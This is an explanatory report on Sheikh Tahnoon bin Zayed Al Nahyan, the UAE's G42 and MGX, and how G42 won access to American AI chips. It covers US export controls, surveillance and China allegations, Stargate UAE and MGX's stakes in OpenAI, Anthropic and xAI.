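# Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan and the UAE's Bid for AI Power

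## Who is Sheikh Tahnoon, and why did G42 worry Washington?

Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan is the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), a federation of seven Gulf monarchies of which Abu Dhabi is the largest and richest. He is also a deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi and a brother of the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed. He chairs funds and companies that together manage more than a trillion dollars. They include G42, which builds artificial intelligence (AI) systems and data centres, and MGX, which invests in AI firms. For years American officials suspected that US technology could reach China through G42, but by the end of 2025 the US government had agreed to let the company buy advanced American AI chips.

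Tahnoon, born in 1968, is a son of Sheikh Zayed, the UAE's founder. Outlook India's profile *Who Is Sheikh Tahnoon Bin Zayed?* (July 2026) says he founded First Gulf Bank in 1992 and entered public life in 1996 as director of his father's private department. He became deputy national security adviser in 2013, and Sheikh Khalifa, then president, promoted him to national security adviser in February 2016. In March 2023 he became chairman of Abu Dhabi's main sovereign wealth fund and then deputy ruler of the emirate, a title he shares with his brother Hazza, according to Gulf News's *Sheikh Tahnoun*. He was still national security adviser and deputy ruler in November 2026, when he met his British counterpart, Jonathan Powell (Al Bayan, *طحنون بن زايد يبحث مع مستشار الأمن القومي البريطاني توسيع التعاون*, 2026). Outlook India describes his security brief as extending well beyond intelligence and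 defence to food, energy and "technological sovereignty", a definition that could cover almost any large investment.

### What he chairs, and what he owns

The Abu Dhabi Investment Authority (ADIA), the largest of the state funds, invests the emirate's oil surplus abroad. Tahnoon chaired its second board meeting of the year in late November 2026, according to Aletihad's *طحنون بن زايد يترأس الاجتماع الثاني لمجلس إدارة جهاز أبوظبي للاستثمار* (2026). In June he had chaired a meeting of the government's Investment Affairs Council, according to Emarat Al Youm's *طحنون بن زايد يترأس اجتماع مجلس الشؤون الاستثمارية* (2026).

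Many published lists of his posts are out of date because they include ADQ, a state holding company whose assets include Etihad Airways, the national nuclear energy company and the Abu Dhabi stock exchange. On 30 January 2026, the emirate's Supreme Council for Financial and Economic Affairs placed ADQ under a newer state fund, L'imad, according to Aletihad's *Supreme Council for Financial and Economic Affairs issues resolution* (2026). The National (2026) put ADQ's assets at more than $263 billion. L'imad's chairman is the crown prince, Sheikh Khaled bin Mohamed, the president's eldest son and Tahnoon's nephew. Semafor's *Abu Dhabi rolls $263B sovereign wealth fund ADQ into new investment vehicle* noted that the announcement did not mention Tahnoon. GDN Online referred to his chairmanship of ADQ in the past tense, but Outlook India still credited him with ADQ six months after the announcement.

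Sheikh Tahnoon's best-documented role at a company tied to the ruling family is at International Holding Company (IHC), a conglomerate listed on the Abu Dhabi exchange. He has chaired it since April 2020, and Semafor still listed it under him after the ADQ merger. Outlook India also lists Royal Group, a private conglomerate of more than 60 companies in property, construction, aviation and hospitality, and First Abu Dhabi Bank, the country's largest lender and the successor to the bank he founded. Those two claims are slightly less certain because the same list is wrong about ADQ.

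Tahnoon chairs two AI companies, G42 and MGX. He chaired MGX's third board meeting of 2026 in October, according to Aletihad's *طحنون بن زايد يترأس الاجتماع الثالث لمجلس إدارة شركة «إم جي إكس»* (2026), and profiles from 2026 still list him as chairman of G42. He also heads Abu Dhabi's AI council, which makes policy for the industry both companies work in.

A fund's chairman presides over the board and can steer where the money goes, but the assets and profits belong to the owner, which in ADIA's case is the Abu Dhabi government. This distinction is easily lost with MGX. *American National Security for Sale*, a partisan 2026 report by the Democratic minority on the US Senate's banking committee, calls MGX a firm "owned and controlled by Tahnoon". But MGX's own disclosure to the US Securities and Exchange Commission in July 2025 lists two chains of holding companies above its management company,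 if *MGX Fund Management Limited*, from the anonymous online dossier Ithildin, summarises it correctly. One chain leads through Mubadala, a state investment company, to the government of Abu Dhabi, and the other leads to G42. MGX asked the commission to keep further ownership details confidential, so Tahnoon's personal share, if he has one, is unknown. *Doing Business with Sheikh Tahnoon*, from the investigative newsletter Whale Hunting, calls the conglomerates under him "affiliated and intermixed" and asks whether he ever earns a profit.

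This also explains why press estimates of the assets he oversees differ. The lowest are about $1.3 trillion. Gulf Business' *HH Sheikh Tahnoon Bin Zayed Al Nahyan*, an entry in a ranking from late 2025, gives more than $1.4 trillion, and Futurism's *Sheikh, Rattle, and Roll* gives $1.5 trillion. ADIA makes up most of any total, and outsiders have to estimate its size. Reports of his appointment in 2023 used $790 billion, and later ones use $1 trillion. For MGX, Gulf Business gives $50 billion and Futurism $100 billion. Since G42 owns part of MGX, adding the two together counts some money twice. Every total that includes ADQ is now too high. Subtracting ADQ's $263 billion from the Gulf Business figure leaves roughly $1.1 trillion.

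### G42 and the chips it wanted

G42, short for Group 42, is a holding group founded in 2018 by Peng Xiao. Xiao, who renounced his American citizenship, is its chief executive. Among its subsidiaries, Khazna runs data centres, Core42 sells cloud computing, Presight analyses data for governments and businesses, and Space42 operates satellites. M42, the health-care arm, employs more than 20,000 people. Inception develops language models, including Jais, an Arabic and English model it released in 2023 with an Abu Dhabi university and the American chip company Cerebras.

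Mubadala took a stake in G42 in 2020, handing over Khazna as part of the deal, and the American private equity firm Silver Lake invested $800 million in 2021. Press accounts still describe Tahnoon as the controlling shareholder, while a US House committee has called G42 government-controlled. The difference hardly mattered to American officials, since either way the customer's chairman was also responsible for the UAE's security.

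The customer wanted chips. Training a large AI model consists mostly of multiplying big tables of numbers, and an advanced AI chip does thousands of these multiplications at once. Developers link tens of thousands of chips in a data centre to train one model, and need more to run the finished model for its users. The resulting processing power is called compute. The best chips come from American designers, above all Nvidia, and the same compute that answers customers' questions can help to design weapons or sift intercepted messages. The US government therefore requires exporters to get a licence before shipping advanced chips to many countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces these rules. It imposed broad controls on chips for China in October 2022, and a year later extended the licence requirement to other countries, including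 the UAE, to stop China from getting around the controls. A Chinese customer could do so without smuggling any chips, by renting time on chips in Abu Dhabi over the internet.

An export licence for G42 depended on trust in its managers and associates, and American officials had two sets of reasons to doubt them.

### The surveillance allegations

The best documented of them concerns Project Raven, a clandestine unit uncovered by Reuters, in which former American intelligence officers hacked phones and computers for the UAE. Three of its members, Marc Baier, Ryan Adams and Daniel Gericke, settled with the US Justice Department in September 2021. HSToday's *Three Former U.S. Intelligence Community and Military Personnel to Pay $1.68M* carries the department's account. The three had first worked for an American contractor that served an Emirati agency with the State Department's approval, on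 condition that it did not target Americans. In January 2016 they moved to an Emirati company that offered more pay and a bigger budget. There, without the necessary licence, they supervised the building of two "zero-click" systems, Karma and Karma 2, which could break into a phone without any action by its owner. The team used them to steal login details and then read people's accounts. The phones' manufacturer closed the first hole in September 2016 and the second in August 2017, after a warning from the FBI, but phones with older software stayed vulnerable.

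Reuters identified the phones as iPhones and some of the targets as activists who had criticised the UAE's human rights record, according to *Ex-US intelligence operatives in UAE hacking case to cooperate with FBI*, a Reuters story reprinted by Fox Business. One source was Lori Stroud, a former US National Security Agency analyst who had worked on the project and turned whistleblower. Other former operatives told Reuters that superiors had promised them Washington's approval. But according to the Justice Department, the men's previous employer had repeatedly told its staff that they would need a separate authorisation. The three admitted breaking hacking and export laws, Axios reported in *3 ex-U.S. intelligence officials confess to hacking for UAE* (2021), and accepted penalties of nearly $1.7 million and a lifetime ban on US security clearances. In return, prosecutors agreed to drop the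 charges after three years of compliance. *Prosecuting Project Raven*, by the American law firm Morrison Foerster, quotes a description of the deal as "extraordinarily lenient".

The Justice Department did not name the Emirati company, but press reports identified it as DarkMatter, a cybersecurity firm that the businessman Faisal al-Bannai founded in Abu Dhabi around 2014. DarkMatter described its work as purely defensive. The department did not name Tahnoon either. His connection to the case is that he became national security adviser a month after the three men changed employers, and the hacking went on for more than three years while he held the post. It is reasonable to infer that he knew of it, but the settlement contains no finding that he ordered or directed anything.

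ToTok is more closely linked to Sheikh Tahnoon and G42, though the public evidence is weaker. The free messaging and calling app launched in 2019 in the UAE, which blocks calls on WhatsApp and Skype, and millions of people downloaded it. That December, The New York Times, in *It Seemed Like a Popular Chat App. It's Secretly a Spy Tool*, reported that the UAE government used it to try to track users' conversations, movements and contacts. The newspaper relied on American officials familiar with a classified assessment and on its own investigation of the app and its developers. It tied ToTok to Pax AI, a data-mining firm with offices in the same Abu Dhabi building as the UAE's signals intelligence agency. According to Fortune's (2019) summary, the report also linked the app's publisher, Breej Holding, to DarkMatter, which the FBI was said to be investigating for possible cybercrimes.

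ToTok is linked to Tahnoon and Xiao through ownership and employment. Press reports named G42 as ToTok's sole registered shareholder and an adopted son of Tahnoon as Breej's sole director, and the Times later wrote that Xiao had run the app before heading G42. Everyone on the Emirati side denied the spying. *UAE denies developing popular Mideast app as spy tool* (Arab News, 2019) quotes the telecommunications regulator as saying that UAE law prohibits "any kind of data breach and unlawful interception". The National covered a video in which a ToTok co-founder insisted that the app had no link to any government, whether Emirati, American or Chinese. Apple and Google removed ToTok from their stores, but the removals don't establish that the app was used for spying. Apple told Fortune only that it was investigating, and Google said only in general terms that it takes reports of privacy violations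 seriously. A company register can confirm the ownership links, but the spying allegation rests on an intelligence assessment that the public has not seen.

### The China allegations

G42's dealings with Chinese companies were mostly public. It built part of its computing infrastructure with Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment. During the Covid-19 pandemic it ran vaccine trials with the state drug company Sinopharm and worked with BGI, a Chinese genomics company, on test kits and on a programme to collect genetic data from the UAE's population. A G42 investment fund, 42X, held a $100 million stake in ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. None of this was illegal in Abu Dhabi, but the US government had blacklisted both Huawei and BGI, and American officials feared that G42's Chinese partners could get access to whatever it bought from the United States.

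The New York Times made these fears public in November 2023, in an investigation by Mark Mazzetti and Edward Wong. According to Senate Banking Democrats' account of the article, US intelligence agencies had warned about G42's ties to companies associated with the Chinese military and about Xiao himself. In his first public response, Xiao said he had not finished reading the article. G42 said it would phase out its Huawei equipment.

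In January 2024 the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party asked for export controls on G42 and related companies. That July, its *Summary of Select Committee Inquiry into Microsoft/G42 Partnership* (2024) restated the committee's finding that G42 had "extensive ties" to several Chinese firms involved in state surveillance and in research for the Chinese military. The committee wrote of a "risk" of a back door, but did not state that any American technology had leaked. It thought Microsoft's planned investment in G42 could be very good for the United States if it was properly vetted first.

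G42 responded in February 2024 that it had sold its investments in China. That July, Bloomberg reported that G42's 42X fund had been taken over by Lunate, an Abu Dhabi investment firm that press accounts say Tahnoon also oversees. Senate Banking Democrats saw the transfer as an attempt to obscure G42's ties to Beijing. A milder reading is that G42 made the promise only for itself and did give up the fund. But if the worry was about Tahnoon's interests in China rather than just G42's, moving the fund to Lunate did little to address it.

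A much more serious allegation came in October 2025, when the Financial Times reported that US intelligence under President Biden had linked technology from G42 to improvements in Chinese missiles. Senate Banking Democrats write that G42 supplied "U.S. technology", but the newspaper's headline referred to technology from the UAE. The difference matters because passing on controlled American technology without permission can break US law, while American export rules place far fewer limits on what an Emirati company does with its own inventions. The report describes conclusions that officials drew from secret intelligence, so outsiders cannot check the evidence or how confident the agencies were.

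The commercial ties are not really in dispute, and G42 effectively admitted to them by promising to cut them. The alleged military transfer is a much more serious matter. If the allegation is true, what American policymakers feared had already happened before Washington approved the chips.

### The "spy sheikh"

The Western press has used these details to cast Tahnoon as a rich spymaster. Wired's January 2025 profile had a headline about a "spymaster sheikh" with a $1.5 trillion fortune who wanted to use it to dominate AI. The Wall Street Journal put "Spy Sheikh" in the headline of its January 2026 report on his stake in World Liberty Financial, the Trump and Witkoff families' cryptocurrency company. Other outlets have repeated the phrase, usually along with the $1.5 trillion figure.

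Documents support parts of this portrait. Decrees and official announcements confirm his offices and most of his chairmanships, and the 2021 American settlement establishes that a company hacked phones for his government. Some of the reporting on the cryptocurrency stake is based on company registrations. Most of the $1.5 trillion described as his "fortune" belongs to the state of Abu Dhabi. The claim that he wants to "dominate" AI is a journalist's interpretation of his investments.

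Other parts of his story come from what people say about him. Bloomberg conducted about four dozen interviews for an April 2024 report on how to get a meeting with him. The Circuit's *Unlocking Access* (2024) names the gatekeepers, who include former Lebanese prime minister Saad Hariri and a former British diplomat. The claim that Tahnoon was once a contender for crown prince is palace speculation, which ended when the president chose his own son.

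The hardest account to verify comes from the Journal, which reported in 2026 that a CIA officer under diplomatic cover at the US embassy in Abu Dhabi, whom it called Gannon, first conducted surveillance on G42 and later advised its chairman. Over several months, according to Outlook India's summary, Gannon examined Xiao's role and the company's partnerships and security, and told Tahnoon what G42 would have to change to win Washington's trust. Gannon and Tahnoon flew to Washington together on a private plane in June 2024.

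## How did G42 gain access to American AI chips?

G42 had to drop its Chinese suppliers, take on an American partner and wait through two US administrations before it could buy advanced chips for itself. First, in 2023, the company held talks with the US Commerce Department and secretly agreed with the Biden administration to turn away from China, according to Bloomberg's *Abu Dhabi Investment Firm Lunate Takes On AI Firm G42's China Fund* (2024). Bloomberg could not establish exactly what G42 had promised to do with its Chinese assets, and this has remained unclear.

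### The break with China

Huawei's equipment was the most urgent problem. American officials allege that Huawei has ties to China's military and that its devices expose customers to Chinese spying. Huawei denies this. In November 2023 Talal Al Kaissi, a G42 executive, said that G42 was working with Microsoft to replace a "legacy technology supplier" (Fortune, 2023). Weeks later Peng Xiao told the Financial Times, "We cannot work with both sides" (quoted in Lim, 2024, *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft's investment*).

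G42 learned what Washington wanted partly through Jonny Gannon, a CIA officer who first watched the company and then advised its chairman, Tahnoon. The agency had sent Gannon back into the field in 2023, after more than two decades of service, according to The Jerusalem Post's summary of a July 2026 Wall Street Journal account. When American intelligence found a possible problem with G42's Chinese ties, he quietly hinted at it so the company could deal with it, according to NDTV's *Inside The Secret CIA Mission That Cleared UAE's Path*. G42 removed its Huawei equipment, and Tahnoon agreed to outside compliance checks.

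If the account is right, Gannon's hints probably sped up the removal of Chinese equipment. They also made his assessment less reliable, because a company that hears of each suspicion in advance can fix the visible problem without changing its practices. Gannon has since left the CIA and, according to NDTV, now helps connect American companies with Emirati officials.

It is less clear whether G42 gave up its Chinese investments. Its 42X fund told the Financial Times in February 2024 that it had withdrawn completely from China, according to DailyAI's *Abu Dhabi-based AI firm G42 cuts ties with Chinese firms* (2024). But when Lunate took over the fund five months later, Bloomberg's sources said that the fund still had stakes in units of ByteDance and the online retailer JD.com. The two statements are hard to reconcile. Critics call the transfer a reshuffle because Lunate was a unit of International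 Holding Company, and Tahnoon's Royal Group, G42's parent, owned most of that company.

### Microsoft's investment

In April 2024 Microsoft announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. The two companies also signed an "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement", which is a contract between private companies rather than a treaty. They drafted it in consultation with the American and Emirati governments. Microsoft said in a November 2025 blog post, *Microsoft's $15.2 billion USD investment in the UAE*, that the agreement binds both companies to meet or exceed US standards on cybersecurity, physical security, export controls, data protection and "know your customer" checks, which establish who is renting a computer. Microsoft is presumably the party best placed to complain if G42 breaches the contract, but it also has $1.5 billion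 at stake in G42's success.

The same post gives the clearest public count of American chips licensed for the UAE before G42 received its own. Under Biden, Microsoft obtained licences that let it build up the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100s, an older chip used here as a unit of measurement. In September 2025 the Trump administration approved the equivalent of 60,400 more A100s, this time as much newer GB300s. The number of GB300s is far smaller because each has the computing power of several A100s.

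Microsoft owns these chips. Smith told Reuters that the second lot would go into the company's own data centres in the UAE, according to Middle East Online's *Microsoft announces $15.2 billion AI investments in UAE*. Microsoft does not specify who holds the model weights, the billions of learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies them has the model. When Microsoft runs a model on its own servers, customers send questions and get answers, so G42 could sell the service without having the weights.

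US officials and lawmakers disagreed about the deal. Tarun Chhabra, a technology adviser at the Biden White House, called it a "positive development" because it pushed out Huawei, Lim reported. Pentagon officials doubted that G42 would ever fully separate from China, according to Bloomberg. In July 2024 the House Select Committee on the CCP asked the National Intelligence Council, which prepares assessments for the whole US intelligence community, to evaluate the risks. The committee wanted the government to withhold approval until the evaluation was done. Plans for a related $1 billion data centre in Kenya fell through in May 2026, according to a Business Insider Africa report cited in DW's *How the Iran war impacts Abu Dhabi's AI plans* (2026).

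### From 500,000 chips to 35,000

G42 had a share in a business with American chips through Microsoft, but Tahnoon wanted chips for G42 itself. He visited the White House in March 2025 and told officials he was eager to work with the United States on AI, according to Wall Street Journal reporting reposted by the blog Message of Wisdom (2026). By then, an entity tied to him had bought nearly half of the Trump and Witkoff families' World Liberty Financial in a deal that was not yet public.

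On 13 May 2025 the Commerce Department withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era regulation that sorted countries into three tiers and capped how many chips the middle tier, which included the UAE, could buy. Two days later, in Abu Dhabi, Presidents Trump and Mohamed bin Zayed attended the unveiling of a planned five-gigawatt, ten-square-mile AI campus. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) sets out the arrangement, which the governments called the AI Acceleration Partnership. G42 would build the campus and American companies would help operate it. The UAE promised strict measures to prevent technology from being diverted, and the two governments would reserve the compute for large American cloud companies and "approved cloud service providers".

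Under a preliminary agreement, the UAE could import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, with 400,000 going to sites run by American companies and 100,000 directly to G42, according to Middle East Eye. Every shipment still needed a licence. American officials worried about China held up the direct sales to G42, and the first licence, in October 2025, reportedly included no chips for the company.

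On 19 November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised the sale of 35,000 GB300 chips to G42, according to Senate Banking Democrats. That was about a third of the number tentatively planned for a single year under the framework. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) estimates that the chips would still be enough to fill a data centre of about 100 megawatts. The department had first pressed the UAE to make the investments it had promised in the United States, and it attached security and reporting conditions to the sale. By early July 2026, nearly fourteen months after the framework, G42 had confirmed only that a "first batch" had arrived, without saying how many chips it contained.

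### The July 2026 rule

On 10 July 2026 BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, removed the licence requirement for certain buyers. The rule, published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, moves the UAE out of two groups of countries that face extra restrictions over missile technology and chemical and biological weapons, and into a group with America's traditional allies in Europe and Asia. This alone would have let almost every company in the UAE buy chips without a licence, because BIS currently enforces its chip licence requirement only for the more restricted groups and for companies with headquarters in them. BIS therefore kept the requirement for the UAE, except when the final recipient and all the end users are on a list of exempt parties.

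UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, are on the list, but state-owned companies and government contractors are not. Eight American companies and their subsidiaries also qualify: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. The only Emirati companies on the list are G42 and Core42. The rule sets no limit on how many chips any of them may buy.

G42 and Core42 have this status only until 6 April 2027. BIS says in its explanation of the rule that if the two "fail to become U.S. companies" by then, they must apply for approval to keep it. The commerce secretary would decide within 30 days, after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. Under a stricter note to the list, the approval lapses automatically unless BIS gives notice otherwise. Read literally, this would require BIS to act even if G42 had become American by the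 deadline. Emirati government agencies face no such deadline, so their access to chips is more secure than that of G42, which Tahnoon chairs.

The BIS rule does not define "U.S. company," which could refer to where G42 is registered, where it has its headquarters or who owns it. According to Just Security, Emirati officials have reportedly promised majority American ownership. In September 2026 Bloomberg reported that G42 was in early talks to bring in American companies as majority owners. Eastmoney's *阿布扎比G42据悉考虑引入美国控股股东 以确保获得先进AI芯片* (2026), a summary in Chinese, adds that G42 was also considering setting up a new entity in the United States and had made no final decision. Selling most of G42 would end its current owners' majority, while a new American entity might hold the chips and leave the rest of the group unchanged.

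In the rule's only sentence on MGX, BIS states that it "intends to favorably review" licence applications involving MGX for chips and servers bound for the UAE. MGX still needs licences, but BIS has signalled that it will probably grant them. Senator Elizabeth Warren attacked the decision and called on Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about it, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). Al Kaissi defended the rule and said it would strengthen AI security, as Combs (2026) reported in *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*.

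### Which safeguard answers which risk?

Supporters of the sales argue that the UAE will build AI data centres in any case, and that refusing to supply them would push Abu Dhabi towards Beijing. If the chips are American, they say, American technology becomes the standard and Washington keeps some influence over how the Emiratis use it. G42's conduct in 2023 and 2024 supports this argument, because it gave up Huawei when it badly wanted Nvidia's chips. But Washington was still withholding the chips when G42 made that concession. The UAE appears to have made no new security commitments in July 2026, and no visible concessions on China or Russia, according to Just Security. The April 2027 deadline is the main leverage the United States still has over G42.

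Critics worry about several dangers, and a safeguard against one may not address another. Smuggling is probably the easiest to guard against, because inspectors can visit a data centre and count the chips. BIS has an export control officer in the UAE, and the July rule still requires a licence if G42 passes chips to an Emirati company that is not on the list.

Counting chips does not reveal who is renting them, and a customer could hide behind a front company. Mattone (2026) reports in *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* that critics of the July rule fear the compute could end up rented to Beijing. The safeguard is the customer check promised in both the Microsoft agreement and the May 2025 framework, but in a G42 data centre, the company that checks the customers also profits from renting to them. According to Just Security, the US government had limited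 Chinese remote access through conditions in the export licences, and those limits disappeared when a licence was no longer needed. BIS's separate restrictions on dangerous uses and users still apply, but they are of little help if nobody finds out who the customer is.

Another danger is that someone could steal a model's weights and run the model anywhere. Cybersecurity and guarded buildings help prevent this, as does letting the American company that owns or licenses the model control the servers. Removing Huawei's equipment closed one possible route for Chinese intelligence. None of these measures would stop G42 from sharing its own know-how with a Chinese partner, which is closer to what the unproven missile allegation describes.

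American ownership would mainly help with enforcement. US authorities can investigate and fine an American parent company more easily than an Emirati one whose chairman is also the UAE's national security adviser. But the data centres would still be in Abu Dhabi, and inspectors would need Emirati cooperation to enter them. If G42 broke its promises, BIS could refuse it more chips but would struggle to recover those already installed.

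### Stargate UAE and the war

The first part of the campus is Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt computing cluster for OpenAI that will cost about $30 billion. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* announced it alongside Emirati investment in the company's US data centres and predicted that the first 200 megawatts, a fifth of the cluster and 4 percent of the planned campus, would go live in 2026.

By December 2025 more than 5,000 people were working on the site, and the steelwork already weighed 1.5 times as much as the Eiffel Tower, according to The National's *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (2025). The third quarter of 2026 passed without any public report that the first 200 megawatts were running. On 17 November, *Abu Dhabi's 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power* (2026), a press release carried by IT Business Net, still described them as "supposed to be live this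 year". Satellite images show that construction continued during the war, according to Just Security. G42 has built a good deal, but there is no public evidence that OpenAI has been able to use any of it.

The war that began when the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026 showed that data centres in the Gulf were vulnerable to military attack, a risk that export controls do not address. In March, Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. In April, Iran's armed forces published a video that named Stargate UAE as a potential target and showed a map of its supposed location. Two people familiar with the project confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and was attacked during the war, according to The Straits Times'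 *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

The war also weakened the business case. Just Security estimated that before the war, the UAE needed about 22 months to connect a 100-megawatt data centre, slightly less than the United States. A six-month delay, a 10 percent rise in construction costs, excluding computer equipment, and annual war insurance at 0.5 percent of the investment would together push the expected return below that of building in America. Those assumptions are fairly modest for a country under missile attack, although the model behind this result leaves out the political reasons for building in Abu Dhabi.

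Six people familiar with the plans told Reuters in September that the UAE was revising the project. Builders would finish the first phase roughly as planned, with added protection against air attack, but the rest would probably go to several sites around the country. Officials were considering interceptors, jamming equipment and underground halls, as well as facilities inside mountains for the most sensitive data, such as the military's. G42 said that work was progressing as planned and that it continuously reviewed the details. Spreading the chips out would make it harder for Iran to destroy them all at once but would also give American inspectors more places to check.

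## What has Abu Dhabi's money bought in AI and in Washington?

While G42 waited for chips, MGX, Sheikh Tahnoon's other AI company, bought shares in the American firms that use them. Abu Dhabi conceived MGX in 2023, shortly after the launch of ChatGPT, and wants it to manage more than $100 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi's $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026). Mubadala and G42 launched it in 2024.

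MGX also invests other people's money. In 2026 it announced that it had raised $49 billion for a single fund, $4 billion above its target, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi's AI investment firm MGX raises $49bn for new fund* (2026). *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders* (Dina, 2026) reported that the money came from sovereign wealth funds in the region, pension funds and other large institutions. By July the fund had invested in 14 companies, including OpenAI, SpaceX and TikTok, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Abu Dhabi's MGX Closes $49B AI Fund, Exceeding Target*. Another of the 14 was Khazna, so MGX has put outsiders' money into a data-centre company controlled by G42, one of MGX's founders.

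Tahnoon chairs MGX's board, and Ahmed Yahia Al Idrissi is chief executive. Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who runs Mubadala, attended the February 2026 board meeting, as did G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, and its general counsel, Martin Edelman, according to Sharjah24's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX first board meeting of 2026* (2026). Al Mubarak is also secretary general of Abu Dhabi's AI council. The same few people therefore choose the investments, run G42, which buys the chips, and make the emirate's AI policy.

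### Shares in three rival labs

MGX owns shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which compete to build the most capable AI models. These stakes give the UAE more private-market exposure to the AI race than any other Gulf state has, according to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026). By May 2026, MGX had invested in OpenAI six times, including the "fifth follow-on" reported in Sharjah24's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX's second board meeting of 2026* (2026). The table lists the main investments and gives the sums for whole funding rounds, because MGX does not usually announce its own share.

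| Lab | Date | Size of the whole round | MGX's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | October 2024 | $6.6 billion | Investor |
| OpenAI | Spring 2025 | $40 billion | Investor |
| OpenAI | March 2026 | $122 billion | Co-lead |
| xAI | December 2024 | $6 billion | Investor |
| xAI | January 2026 | $20 billion | Investor |
| Anthropic | February 2026 | $30 billion | Co-lead |
| Anthropic | May 2026 | $65 billion | Investor |
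| Anthropic | November 2026 | Stock market listing | Bought more shares |

A co-lead investor normally helps set the price and provides a large part of the money, but does not automatically get a board seat. MGX has announced no board seat or special voting rights at any of the three labs.

MGX's stake in Anthropic has already made a large paper profit. MGX already held some shares when it co-led a funding round in February 2026 that valued the company at $380 billion. Three months later the valuation was $965 billion. After Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq in November, an MGX spokesperson told Bloomberg that the stake had gained about $20 billion, according to *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026).

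MGX's stake in xAI gave it an interest in another business when xAI merged with SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. SpaceX rents computing power to AI developers, and MGX's directors credited this business with speeding up its revenue growth, Al Bayan reported in October. MGX can therefore profit from both the labs and the companies that rent them computing power.

### Pledges and purchases

The largest project MGX has backed is the Stargate Project, a programme to build data centres for OpenAI in the United States at a planned cost of $500 billion. OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) named SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX as the initial equity funders. Fortune (2025) listed Oracle only as a technology partner, though it was also a funder. Microsoft and Nvidia were technology partners but were not on OpenAI's list of funders.

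MGX's planned share of Stargate was modest. The Information reported that MGX and Oracle would contribute $7 billion between them, against $19 billion each from OpenAI and SoftBank, according to Data Center Dynamics' *OpenAI and SoftBank to both invest $19bn in Stargate*. Later in 2025 The Decoder, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that MGX still had no binding agreement. More than a year after the announcement, the joint venture had no staff and was not developing any data centres, according to The Decoder's *Stargate's $500 billion AI infrastructure project reportedly stalls over unresolved disputes*. OpenAI was getting its compute through separate deals with Oracle, SoftBank and others. Construction began on some Stargate sites, but there is no public confirmation that MGX has paid for any of it.

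The purchase of Aligned Data Centers, by contrast, closed on 21 July 2026. MGX bought the company with BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, and the AI Infrastructure Partnership, whose founders also include Microsoft and Nvidia. The deal valued Aligned at about $40 billion, including debt, and the buyers committed another $5 billion for expansion, according to Aligned Data Centers (2026). Aligned has 51 campuses in the Americas with 6.4 gigawatts of capacity, some of it only planned. Kruppa and Gardizy, in *UAE Fund MGX Quietly Becomes One of the Biggest Data Center Financiers*, reported that MGX would be Aligned's largest shareholder. This probably gives Tahnoon's firm more say over Aligned than it has over any of the AI labs.

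France falls in between. The UAE said in 2025 that it might invest up to €50 billion in French data centres (Che, 2025, *MGX, Bpifrance, Mistral, Nvidia Create JV for French AI Campus*). The first concrete project is a 1.4-gigawatt campus near Paris that MGX is developing with Nvidia, the French AI company Mistral and the state investment bank Bpifrance. Gulf News' *Nvidia, UAE's MGX plan to build Europe's largest data center* put the partners' combined investment at €8.5 billion, about a sixth of the €50 billion. The campus has contracted for 240 megawatts of grid power by the end of 2027 and 700 megawatts before the end of 2029, according to the French grid operator RTE (2026). In June 2026 the partners raised their national target to three gigawatts, though they had not yet chosen a second site (Gulf Today, 2026, *MGX, Mistral and Bpifrance scale Campus AI to 3GW across France*).

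### Sam Altman's search for Gulf money

OpenAI's connection with Tahnoon is older than MGX. In October 2023 OpenAI and G42 announced a partnership to sell services built on OpenAI's models to banks, energy companies, hospitals and governments in the UAE and the wider region. G42 would provide local computing capacity through Microsoft's cloud.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was looking for investors for new chip factories and the data centres and power supply to go with them. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2024 that he had met Tahnoon, among others, and that the plan might require as much as $7 trillion. That is more than the annual economic output of any country except the United States and China, and nobody has provided anything close to it.

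Abu Dhabi's money has given Tahnoon two ways to reach the management of Sam Altman's OpenAI. He chairs MGX, which began buying OpenAI shares in October 2024 and joined the Stargate Project three months later. He also chairs G42, which then agreed to build Stargate UAE, one of OpenAI's largest planned foreign data centres.

### Cerebras, a customer's investment

G42 has mattered more to Cerebras as a customer than as a shareholder. Cerebras, a Californian company, makes AI chips the size of a dinner plate, each from a whole silicon wafer. When it applied to list its shares in September 2024, its prospectus showed that G42 had provided 83 percent of its revenue in 2023 and 87 percent in the first half of 2024. G42 also owned a small stake and had agreed to buy another $335 million of shares.

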